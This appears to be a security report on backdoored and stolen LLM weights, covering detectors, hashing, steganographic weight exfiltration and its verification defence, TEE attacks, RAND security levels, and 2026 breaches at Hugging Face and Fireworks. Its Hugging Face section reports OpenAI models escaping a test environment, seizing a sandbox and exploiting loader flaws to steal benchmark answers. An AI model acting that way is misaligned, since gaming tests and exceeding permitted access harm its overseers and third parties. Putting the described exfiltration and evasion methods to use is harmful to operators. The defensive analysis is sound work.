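| Statistical detector | 91% | 9% | 10% |

Astra gave no verdict on the remaining edited models or on 99% of the clean ones. Its alarms are informative, but an operator could almost never use it to confirm that a model is clean. Opus 5.5 did classify some models as clean, including two in five of the edited ones.

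The detector did best, catching 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagging 3 of 31 clean ones. It would still be hard to use on a large site. If 10 out of 10,000 uploaded models had this kind of backdoor, the detector would catch about nine but also flag around 970 clean models, so only about one in a hundred flagged models would have the backdoor. The test models were also variants of the same three models and the same attack that the researchers used to develop the detector. An attacker who knows how the detector works could try a different edit.

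Tanveer's scanner had the same difficulty with clean models. It identified four of five backdoored models but labeled the fifth and all 17 clean ones "suspicious". Its results can help an investigator decide where to look, but an operator can't use them to confirm that a model is safe.

Altered weights are easier to detect when the operator has a trusted original, because the operator can subtract one set of weights from the other. But companies often train a downloaded model further, which also changes many weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of such changes and a description of what the training was supposed to do. The language model found some backdoors, but Bulut couldn't show that it did better than a short script given the same page. It found none in LoRA adapters, small files of adjustments that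 an operator adds to a model.

An adapter can also be harmless with one version of a model and harmful with another. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that activates only when the operator combines the adapter with a quantized model. A company that tests the adapter with the full-precision model and then deploys the quantized one could miss the attack. The remedy is to test the exact combination that customers will use.

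Ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors because they average over typical use, as *SilentCall* (2026) found with an agent that made hidden tool calls. The paper recommends varying the context, tools and other conditions, and testing harder wherever the model's behaviour starts to shift. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* offers some support for varied testing. Edits designed around Yelp reviews also affected text without the trigger, but the researchers saw this only when they tried a wider range of text from IMDb. Any test of reasonable length could still miss a rare trigger, such as one customer's account number.

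### Signatures and hashes for model files

Checking that a file hasn't changed is much easier than checking that it is safe. An operator can record the file's cryptographic hash when the company approves a model, and have the server check the file against that hash each time it loads the model. At two gigabytes a second, this would take about seven minutes for an 810-gigabyte model. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so the check would catch any edit described here that an intruder made after approval.

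The hash check has to cover every file that affects the model's answers, including the chat template and any adapters. The approved hashes need to be on a machine that the inference server can't write to, or an intruder could replace the hash along with the file. Even then, an intruder with full control of the server could skip the check or change the weights in memory after loading. Giving the server read-only access to the stored weights would at least keep the master copy intact.

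A hash from a download page proves little if an attacker controls the page. A digital signature is stronger because it links the file to the holder of a signing key. Zeng and colleagues recommend a signed record that also lists which earlier model the file came from and how its makers changed it. They add that this record shows who signed a model and whether it has changed, but not whether it is safe. If an employee plants a backdoor before the company signs the file, the signature will still be valid.

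Signatures also stop applying when somebody converts a model. Makers usually publish full-precision weights, and volunteers produce many of the quantized files that people run. The original signature can't cover those files, and whoever converts the model could add a backdoor. A company with the necessary hardware can avoid the problem by checking the original's signature and quantizing the model itself.

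### Noticing a changed model from outside

Customers can't inspect a provider's files, but they can regularly ask the model the same questions and see whether the answers change. Some interfaces also return log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used these to detect changes as small as one step of further training, at a fraction of the cost of earlier methods.

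Other methods are designed to detect whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. *KBF* (2026) compares answers at the edge of a model's knowledge, including wrong answers that the model gives consistently. *API-TAIL* (2026) could detect a service that sent only 10% of requests to a different model, using a few hundred requests that cost cents. It stayed within its false alarm limit on all 26 honest services tested.

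Honest services are a harder test than they might seem, because the same weights can give different answers on different equipment. Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on one combination of software and GPU and 56% on another, enough to reverse the answer. Moving a model to new GPUs could therefore trigger a sensitive alarm. (The researchers could also identify the inference server from answers alone, perfectly when the model always picked its most likely token. An attacker could use that to choose which published flaws to try.)

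An alarm doesn't reveal the cause of a change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, quantization and a new system prompt among the possible causes. The operator can compare the time of the alarm with a record of approved changes, but an outside customer usually has no such record.

These tests work best against tampering that affects every user. They are likely to miss a backdoor if none of the questions contains the trigger, especially if the edit changes the model's other answers as little as Tanveer's did. They would also miss a gateway that alters answers for only one employee, unless the test uses that employee's account.

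Operators can help locate tampering by running the same test twice, once through the gateway as an ordinary user and once directly on the inference server. If only the answers through the gateway have changed, the tampering is probably in the gateway. If both have changed, the weights and the server's own settings are the next things to check. Recomputing a sample of real users' answers on a separate machine also covers requests that testers might not think of. If that machine has a clean copy of the weights, the comparison could reveal a backdoor when a user's request happens to trigger it.

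## Stealing model weights: what it takes and an experiment in detecting it

An intruder can steal a model's weights with only read access, whereas altering them requires write access. The program that serves the model can always read the weights. To compute each token, the GPU multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, so a usable copy of them stays in its memory while the model is running.

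Disk encryption doesn't stop an intruder who controls the inference server from copying the weights. The operating system decrypts a file for any program with permission to open it, and the intruder has the server's permissions. Disk encryption mainly protects the weights on a stolen or discarded drive. An operator could also encrypt the weight file separately and release the key only when the server starts, but the intruder could then copy the decrypted weights from memory. Some methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes them as often too slow for language models.

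Rules about staff access have a similar gap. In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-person authorisation for access to weights among its security controls. This makes it harder to steal the weights through one dishonest employee or one hacked staff account. But an inference server has to reload its model after every restart, presumably without two people approving it, so an intruder on the server may have access that no single employee has.

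### How long a copy takes to leave

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A thief would need 112 seconds to send it over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre.

| Model | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, 4 bits each | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 47 minutes | 3 days |
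| 70 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 13 days |
| 405 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 810 GB | 11 minutes | 18 hours | 75 days |

The first row shows the second row's model after quantization. An intruder who controls the server could quantize the weights before sending them. The stolen copy would probably be somewhat worse, but a limit on transfer speed would give the defender only a quarter as much time as it would with the original weights.

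Egress limits slow the transfer so that the operator has time to notice it. At 10 Gbit/s the weights are gone before anyone has read the alert, while at 1 Mbit/s the operator has almost two weeks. The limit doesn't stop the theft, so somebody still has to look for a server that sends data at its maximum rate all night. In the second Ray campaign, one reverse shell stayed open for 22 hours, long enough to send the 140 GB model seven times at 100 Mbit/s.

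The limit also belongs on separate network equipment, because an intruder could remove one set on the server itself. It should apply to all the machines together. If 100 servers hold the same model and each may send 1 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls them all can take a different hundredth of the weights from each and have the whole model in about three hours. The storage that holds the weight files needs its own limit, because someone with stolen cloud credentials might copy them to another account without going through an inference server.

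On May 22, 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave its systems, as one of more than 100 security measures introduced with Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. The announcement gives no figure for the limit. Anthropic expected to lower it over time until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems". The word "preliminary" suggests that the controls were still some way from that goal. Anthropic also found that setting limits forced it to work out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

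The provider can't set its total limit below the traffic its customers pay for. A typical text answer takes up about two kilobytes, so a server limited to 1 Mbit/s could still send around 60 answers a second, but a large provider's answers add up. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a service that sends a terabyte of text a day, or about 500 million answers. That is an average of 93 Mbit/s, and less than three and a half hours of it equals the size of the 140 GB model. A patient thief could therefore try to send the weights out as answers.

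### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Rinberg and colleagues, including a researcher from Anthropic, studied how a thief could smuggle out model weights using steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. The intruder controls the inference server and has an accomplice with a customer account. The accomplice asks ordinary questions, and the server returns answers that read normally but whose exact wording encodes pieces of the weights. The accomplice then decodes the pieces and puts them together. This threat is hypothetical, and the paper doesn't describe anyone stealing a model this way.

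The attack is possible because a language model usually has several reasonable choices for the next token. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, a free choice of token can carry 17 bits of data, but the text would be gibberish. A choice between two equally natural words carries one bit and keeps the text readable.

Simple filters catch only crude versions of the attack. One kind searches for suspicious patterns, such as long runs of digits, and another uses a language model to flag improbable text. An attacker who chooses only among natural-sounding words can get past both.

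Rinberg and colleagues therefore wanted a limit that would hold for any method of hiding data, including ones nobody has thought of. They defined the problem as a game, as cryptographers often do. The attacker first prepares an encoder for the server and a decoder for the accomplice, and the two may share secrets. The encoder then receives a random string of *n* bits, representing the weights, and has to write an answer that contains it. A program called the warden inspects the answer, and the attacker loses if the warden flags it. Otherwise the decoder tries to recover the string, and the attacker wins only if every bit is correct.

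A blind guess wins with probability 2^−*n*. For two chosen numbers α and ε, the warden counts as secure if it flags honest answers with probability at most α and no attacker can beat a blind guess by more than ε. The first condition rules out a warden that flags every answer, which would stop all thieves but also block all customers.

### Recomputing the answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The program computes its random choices from a starting number called the seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, a server that hasn't been tampered with should produce the same answer every time.

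The proposed defence uses this fact by having the front-end server record each prompt and answer, along with the seed and the model version. A separate verification server then checks a random sample of these records. It runs the prompt and recorded answer through the model in one pass, like the prefill phase of ordinary serving, and works out which token the model should have produced with that seed at each position. It does this rather than generate a new answer because a single different token would change the rest of the text. If the front-end server has hidden data in an answer, some of the recorded tokens won't match.

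Even an uncompromised server may not produce exactly the same output when it reruns a request. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on details such as how many other requests the GPU is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the server picks. In the experiments, this could happen at about 2% of tokens. An attacker could hide data in those choices, since an uncompromised server could have picked either token.

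The verifier therefore can't require an exact match. For each token, it estimates the probability that an honest server with ordinary rounding differences would have picked that token with that seed, and it flags the token if the estimate is below a threshold. To avoid being flagged, the attacker has to choose a token that passes. If *A* tokens pass, the choice can carry at most log₂ *A* bits, which is zero bits for one token and one bit for two.

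Suppose 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have only one. An answer can then carry an average of 0.02 bits per token, compared with 17 for a free choice. Rinberg and colleagues prove a limit close to this for an attacker with limited computing time whose accomplice doesn't know the seed. They acknowledge that the assumption of independent branching points, each with two choices, is a simplification. (Another of their theorems is meant to give a tighter limit under stricter conditions. With the same values, its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, which is much looser, so the formula probably contains a mistake.)

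On real answers from the largest model the researchers tested, the scoring method gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score. They added a second check based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the random choice, because honest servers mostly pick from the top few. In the main results, a low-scoring token among the model's top eight counts as "suspicious" and can carry at most three bits of data. A low-scoring token outside the top eight counts as "dangerous", and the researchers assume it carries as much data as a completely free choice.

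### What the tests measured

The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models with between 3 billion and 30 billion weights. They had vLLM answer 500 prompts from a collection of real chats, using up to 500 tokens per answer. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four, they calculated that the verifier would limit hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. That would slow a thief down at least 200-fold. If a service sent out a terabyte a day and its model took up a terabyte, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

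The researchers didn't simulate a thief in these tests, but generated honest answers and calculated the most data that anyone could have fitted into choices the verifier would accept. The result therefore doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method, and a real attacker would probably manage less. But the 500 prompts were ordinary ones, and the accomplice, who can choose the questions, might get more data out by searching for prompts with many branching points. Rinberg and colleagues leave this question open, and it seems the most important one to test next.

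The one-day starting point underestimates the time a thief would need, because it assumes that stolen data fills every answer to every customer, which customers would notice. A thief who used only 1% of the traffic would need about 100 days without verification and, by the same arithmetic, around 55 years with it.

The false alarm rate is uncertain because it is given as below 10⁻² (1%) in the paper's abstract but as 10⁻²%, a hundred times lower, in its list of contributions. If the rate applies to individual tokens, a service that generates a billion tokens a day would get either 10 million or 100,000 false flags, too many for staff to investigate one by one. The operator has to add up the scores by customer, machine or period and look for unusually high totals. The best grouping depends on how the thief has spread the data, and the researchers deliberately leave that choice to each operator.

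Checking answers should take much less computation than generating them, because the verifier needs only a sample, and processing a finished text in one pass uses the hardware roughly three to five times as efficiently as writing it token by token. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. For the same chance of including at least 100, the verifier needs 12,460 answers, which is 0.0025% of the 500 million in the earlier example. The larger sample is more realistic, because a single answer may not contain enough evidence to stand out. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without repeating it, would give a stronger guarantee, but they take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

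After an alarm, the operator can slow down the customer's account or isolate the machine that produced the answers. A stricter system would hold each answer until the verifier had passed it and regenerate any that failed. This could stop a theft in progress, but the verifier would have to check every answer, and customers would wait longer. The method also finds ordinary faults in the serving software.

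### What the method takes on trust

The experiment covers only data hidden in the text of answers. It assumes the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen drive, an employee's laptop or a signal hidden in the timing of replies. An operator with a poorly configured firewall would gain little from recomputing answers, since the thief could upload the files directly.

The records also have to be complete and accurate, because a thief could otherwise escape the check by sending answers without recording them, or by recording a clean answer and sending a different one. The front-end server, which the intruder is assumed not to control, therefore has to keep the log. The thief also cannot know which answers the verifier will sample.

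Keeping the verification server safe is harder. If it runs the same version of vLLM as the inference servers, the same flaw may let the intruder into both. Rinberg and colleagues suggest running simpler, slower code on it, or an older copy of the software from before the break-in. The verification server also has a copy of the weights, so it is another place to steal them from. But it only has to send out verdicts, so the operator can restrict its outgoing traffic much more tightly than an inference server's.

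The seed that determines the model's random choices also needs protection. A thief who can pick the seed could try different ones until an honest answer happens to contain the right bits, and every token in that answer would pass. Services that let customers set the seed would have to combine the customer's number with a secret key before using it, so that the accomplice couldn't predict the result.

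The tests also left out speculative decoding, which many services use to answer faster. Some versions accept any token that is likely enough, even if the main model would have picked a different one. That would give a thief more tokens to choose from when hiding data, although the researchers think they could extend the method to cover speculative decoding.

### Confidential computing

Egress control and recomputed answers both deal with an intruder who can already read the weights. Confidential computing, which AEGIS uses to hide conversations from a router's operator, can hide weights too. The operator stores them encrypted, and a key server releases the key only after the hardware has confirmed that an approved program is running inside a protected area.

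This protects the weights from someone who breaks into the operating system or another program on the same machine. It doesn't protect them from a flaw in the serving program if that program runs inside the protected area and handles the weights in readable form. An attacker who took over Triton or SGLang would then already be inside the protected area. GIFT is one design that avoids this problem, by keeping vLLM outside and putting only a small monitor in charge of the GPUs.

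Older protected areas also have too little memory and speed for a large model. Newer processors and NVIDIA's GPUs are beginning to solve this problem, but Saini and colleagues say their availability is limited. Many designs therefore use partial shielding, in which the protected area stores some secret data and an ordinary GPU does the computationally intensive work. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed how to break a common form of partial shielding.

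One design they attacked, TransLinkGuard, shuffles the weights before giving them to the GPU. The shuffled weights are useless without the order, which is kept only in the protected area. During a calculation, the protected area has to send the GPU numbers arranged in the matching order, and an observer could work out the order from them. To prevent this, the protected area first adds random noise to the numbers. The GPU multiplies the noisy numbers by the weights and returns the result, and the protected area subtracts the noise's contribution.

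That subtraction is difficult because, to find the contribution of fresh noise, the protected area would have to multiply the noise by the full set of weights, which is the work the GPU was meant to do. Designers avoid this by preparing a small set of noise patterns and their contributions in advance, then mixing the patterns in new random proportions each time. The mixtures look random, but they all combine the same few patterns. An attacker who controls the GPU and records enough exchanges can work out what the patterns have in common, remove their effect with algebra and recover the secret order.

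The attack recovered one layer's secrets from Llama 3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. Saini and colleagues also report that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights.

A similar attack defeats the checks that two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect tampered GPU results. Both systems mix test questions with known answers into the real work. They build every test from ten stored examples, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and tamper with everything else.

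Saini and colleagues assumed that the hardware worked perfectly, with no physical tampering and no leaks through timing or power use. Their results therefore apply to reused noise and don't show that full confidential computing is broken. A design that puts the whole GPU inside the protected area doesn't need the noise, but it still depends on the hardware assumption, and an operator who rents machines can't easily check who has physical access to them. Saini and colleagues also assumed that the model runs on a customer's own device, where the owner has unlimited time to record exchanges. An intruder on a company's server would have to avoid detection for the hours the attack takes.

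### RAND's security levels

How much of this an operator needs depends on who might want the model. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed that question in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND that followed an interim version in 2023. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated how feasible each would be, and defined five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop:

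| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take whatever is easy |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The same organisations when the target is a top priority |

The groups that mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters scanned the internet for open systems, so SL2 should have been enough to keep them out. Anthropic aimed its 2025 measures mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closest to SL3. Rinberg and colleagues present their method as a step from SL3 to SL4. They don't suggest using it alone, and recomputing answers would make little sense on a server that still accepts an example password.

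The 2024 levels are still in use, and later work mostly builds on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an effort to define what SL5 requires in practice, including physical security and protection from insiders. The first revision of an SL5 standard concentrates on work that takes years to arrange, such as new buildings and hardware, so that companies could still reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme for reaching it. These definitions and plans don't establish which level any company has reached.

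RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) adapts the framework to the methods that companies use to improve their models. It lists 44 ways to steal these methods, in nine categories, and again proposes five levels. Unlike weights, a valuable idea can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen, so limiting how fast data leaves the building does little to protect it.

### Confirmed thefts

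It is hard to find a confirmed case of an intruder copying a complete model from a hacked inference server. The researchers who documented the attacks on Ray, LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra reported stolen credentials, and sometimes stolen data, but no stolen weights, even though some of the Ray clusters held proprietary models.

The hosting company Fireworks AI said that on October 24, 2026, an intruder got access to incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers, along with datasets and secrets, according to *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026). *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions datasets and "other AI-related data" but not weights. The intruder reached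 development machines rather than the servers that answer customers, and access to files doesn't prove that anyone copied them.

Incomplete weights may be worthless, because a model with missing layers doesn't run properly. But they could be most of what a thief needs if the rest of the model is public. Fireworks, for example, runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, and a customer's private version may differ from the public one only by an adapter. A 200-megabyte adapter would take 16 seconds to copy out at 100 Mbit/s. Egress control therefore protects companies that adapt public models much less than it protects companies with a huge model of their own.

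The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that thefts are rare. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a company that keeps no record of outgoing traffic may never find out. A state that had stolen a leading model would also have good reason to keep its use secret. On the other hand, most of the intruders described so far wanted keys or computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which are easier ways to make money. Cornelißen reports that Fireworks linked its attack to a group that resells stolen access to language models, which is a simpler business than running a stolen model.

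Weights can also leak without a server break-in, through people who have permission to use the model. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. Egress control would not have helped, because Meta had let the researchers download the files.

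## Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, 2026: breaches of companies that host models

In 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face, which stores models and datasets for download, and Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. As far as either company has disclosed, the intruders didn't use a published flaw that a patch would have fixed. Both companies hold files and keys that belong to many other organisations, so one break-in can harm people who have never operated an inference server.

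### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and onto the internet while the company was testing their hacking ability on its own machines. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to the test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, and looked for a way to cheat by getting them.

The models, working as an autonomous agent, first took over a computer outside both companies. It belonged to Modal, which rents out sandboxes, or isolated environments for running code. One Modal customer had published an address where anyone could run code in its sandboxes without logging in, the same mistake that the owners of open Ray clusters had made. The agent got administrator rights in the sandbox and ran the rest of its campaign from there. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that Modal's own platform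 and isolation had held (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The sandbox had no direct network path into Hugging Face's cluster, so the agent got in by submitting a dataset, as any user can. Hugging Face's servers process datasets automatically, and each dataset can include a configuration file that controls how they load it. The summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (July 27, 2026), describes two flaws in the loading program. Schneier (2026) reprints that summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

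One involved HDF5, a file format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file can store its numbers in a separate file and give only that file's location. The agent gave the location of files on Hugging Face's server, and the loader read them and returned the contents as if they were data. This gave the agent the program's source code and its environment variables, which included secrets and tokens.

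The other flaw let the agent run code. The loader used Jinja2, the same tool involved in SGLang's chat template flaw, to fill in a template from the dataset's configuration, and the agent hid commands in that template.

Hugging Face's original notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), came out on July 16 and described both flaws as ways to run code. The later account is more specific and probably more accurate, because investigators had another 11 days to study the logs.

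OpenAI calls the flaws its models used zero-days, meaning flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maintainers know about them. It says the models also used stolen credentials, possibly the ones they read through the HDF5 flaw. Secure Blink, a security company, noted soon after the first notice that Hugging Face had not published a CVE number, a range of affected versions or a patch advisory for either flaw. If the faulty loader runs only on Hugging Face's servers, nobody else has anything to patch, but the technical details would still help other companies that load strangers' datasets in a similar way.

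### What the agent reached

From its first container, the agent took control of the host machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters. It also got into the cloud metadata service and the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agent entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and that the company cut off its access on July 13. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign, which lasted about four and a half days. The agent was inside the company's systems for about two and a half of those days.

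The agent collected the output of its commands through Hugging Face's own API and datasets it controlled, so blocking unfamiliar outgoing connections would not have stopped it.

The only customer content the agent read was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym, another hacking benchmark. It also read operational records of searches people had made in datasets. Dubach warns that the five datasets are the customer content Hugging Face identified, not a measure of how far the agent got. The agent was looking for test answers, and an intruder who wanted private data to sell would probably have used the same access to take more.

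Hugging Face detected the intrusion using software that looks for unusual activity and a language model that separates real warnings from noise. Several signals together revealed the break-in. The company hasn't disclosed when the first one appeared, but it has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches an employee within minutes on any day of the week. The change suggests that a warning may have gone unread for part of that weekend.

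OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity separately. Hugging Face had begun shutting the agent out before the two companies were in contact. Hugging Face didn't identify the intruder in its July 16 notice, and OpenAI publicly took responsibility five days later (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

While stopping the intrusion, the investigators recovered some of the agent's own logs from the sandbox at Modal and matched them with records from Hugging Face's servers. This evidence was unusually good, because a victim with only its own logs can't normally see what an attacker tried or prepared elsewhere. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI also contributed to the 23-page report. OpenAI's help probably made the report more complete, but the report isn't fully independent of the company whose models carried out the attack.

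### Checking hosted models for changes

Millions of people run files from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered a popular model there could do more harm than one who copied it. In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. It gave a weaker assurance about public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), saying it had found "no evidence of tampering".

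The reliability of this finding depends on how Hugging Face checked the models, which neither the notice nor the later summary explains. The summary is more definite than the notice, however, and rules out any effect on customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages apart from the five datasets.

A host can narrow the search by comparing each file's hash with a protected record from before the break-in. If a file has changed, the host can look up which account changed it and ask the owner to confirm the change. At Hugging Face, this would limit the check to about two and a half days of uploads. Files signed by their makers would be quicker to check.

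An intruder who steals a user's access token can upload a file under that user's name, and the user may be the only person who knows it isn't theirs. As a precaution, Hugging Face asked its users to replace their tokens and review recent account activity.

### Two break-ins at Fireworks

On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the intruder had read environment variables from evaluation jobs, which customers use to test models, in a limited number of accounts. Customers had stored keys and tokens for other services in these variables. In its first bulletin, on October 9, Fireworks reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or traffic.

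One month later, Fireworks revised that statement. It had hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and on November 9 it disclosed that the intruder had also reached account and billing information. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) lists the exposed information as addresses, invoices, balances and records of use. Fireworks doesn't store payment card numbers.

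The other break-in came through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The provider had a security incident on October 23, and the next day an intruder went through it to reach those machines and ran an unauthorised program on them, which exposed more customer data. 杨 reports that Fireworks detected this the same day and saw no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems after October 25. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

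The "other AI-related data" in Greig's report included incomplete model weights from a limited set of customer accounts, but it is unclear which break-in exposed them. Cornelißen dates the access to October 24, while Claims Journal attributes it to the early October breach, and David also describes it as a finding of the investigation into that breach. If Claims Journal and David are right, the weights leaked through stolen credentials rather than from a development machine.

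The weights may still be useful to a thief, although 杨 describes them as unfinished. That could mean they are copies saved partway through training. Such a copy is a working model, and it may be almost as good as the final version if training was nearly done.

Fireworks blames the early October break-in on a group that resells stolen model access. Such resale, known as LLMjacking, leaves the owner of the stolen key with the bill. Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant warned on November 2 that some companies had run up abnormal charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to 杨. Fireworks did not say who was responsible for the later break-in, according to Claims Journal.

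### What happened to Fireworks' customers

Three well-known customers have each described losses from an incident they trace to Fireworks, but David points out that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all three incidents.

| Customer | What Fireworks had | What the intruder reached | How the customer found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Login to a cloud environment that Uber had built for it | Drivers' licence data | Its provider told it on October 9 |
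| Cursor | Key to a read-only storage area | Records of coding sessions, then internal tools | Its own monitoring |
| Notion | Chats for an analysis feature | Chat transcripts | Fireworks told it from November 2 |

The intruder read Uber's data on October 7, the day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials and began containing it. Uber's alerts didn't go off, presumably because the intruder used the supplier's valid login and the activity looked much like the supplier's own.

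The intruder used one key to gain much wider access at Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor had shared records of its coding agent's sessions with Fireworks, mostly from 2025 and only from users whose settings allowed their data to be used for training. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, a small number of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The intruder used them to enter some of Cursor's internal tools, where they found archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.

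One of the stolen credentials gave the intruder access to the cache behind Cursor's extension marketplace. On October 29 they placed altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension there. The copies were available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received one. The key from Fireworks only allowed reading files, but those files contained other keys, which let the intruder send malicious software to programmers.

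The Fireworks breach exposed text typed by customers of Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Notion used Fireworks to classify conversations with Notion AI for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) reports that under 1% of workspaces were affected. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the chats had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from, but a name or project mentioned in a chat can still identify its author. Notion advised affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into the chats.

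Fireworks also says that its inference service doesn't keep prompts or answers by default, and that it has no evidence of leaked inference traffic. This is compatible with Notion's loss, because the stolen transcripts were in a dataset Notion used for classification jobs, and a promise not to keep live traffic doesn't cover files a customer stores with the host. An insurance company that checks only whether its provider retains prompts could easily miss a folder of claimants' letters its own staff uploaded for a test.

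### The limits of patching

The agent got into Hugging Face through flaws that had no advisory or patch, so subscribing to advisories and patching within hours would not have kept it out. A company that writes its own software for handling customers' files also has to look for flaws in that software.

A host can also assume that some uploaded file will eventually take over the program that reads it. If the loader had run in a disposable container with no secrets in its environment variables and no route to the metadata service or the internal network, the HDF5 flaw would have exposed little beyond source code. The template flaw would have given the agent access only to a nearly empty container. Hugging Face has closed both flaws and added stricter admission controls, which are rules about what its clusters can run.

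As far as anyone knows, patching has less to do with the Fireworks case, because a valid login works just as well on a fully patched server. But Fireworks hasn't explained how someone first obtained its internal credentials, and the breach may have begun with an unpatched server. The same is possible at the cloud provider.

Patching is still worthwhile against the people who broke into LiteLLM and Kestra through published flaws. But patching alone isn't enough, since more than two-thirds of the breaches in Verizon's figures didn't begin with an exploited flaw.

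### Containing the intruder and revoking secrets

A model host that finds an intruder has to cut off their access while preserving the evidence and, if possible, keeping the service running. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Fireworks isolated the affected systems, removed permissions that accounts didn't need and stopped the intruder from creating new credentials. Without that last measure, someone with enough internal access could issue themselves a new key whenever the company cancelled an old one.

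Fireworks also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch inference and some kinds of training, and moved certain training jobs to an environment with extra network and storage protection. These changes were less convenient for customers, but they left the company with fewer routes to watch while it didn't know what the intruder still controlled. Cursor went further. It switched off far more services than its evidence required and restored each one after checking it.

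After a breach, a host can cancel its own credentials in minutes, but it can't cancel a customer's key to another service. Only the customer or that service can, and a key that an intruder may have taken still works after the host deletes its copy. The same was true of the login that Uber gave its supplier and the key that Cursor issued to Fireworks. A host therefore has to warn customers early, and the timing at Uber shows how little time there may be.

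Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs of the intruding agent's actions with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days. The model also helped separate the agent's real effects from decoy activity.

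Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident, which seems sensible for a company with its own GPUs. A smaller company could arrange special access with a commercial provider in advance, but it would then be sending that provider logs full of stolen credentials. Hugging Face avoided this by running the model itself.

### Telling customers

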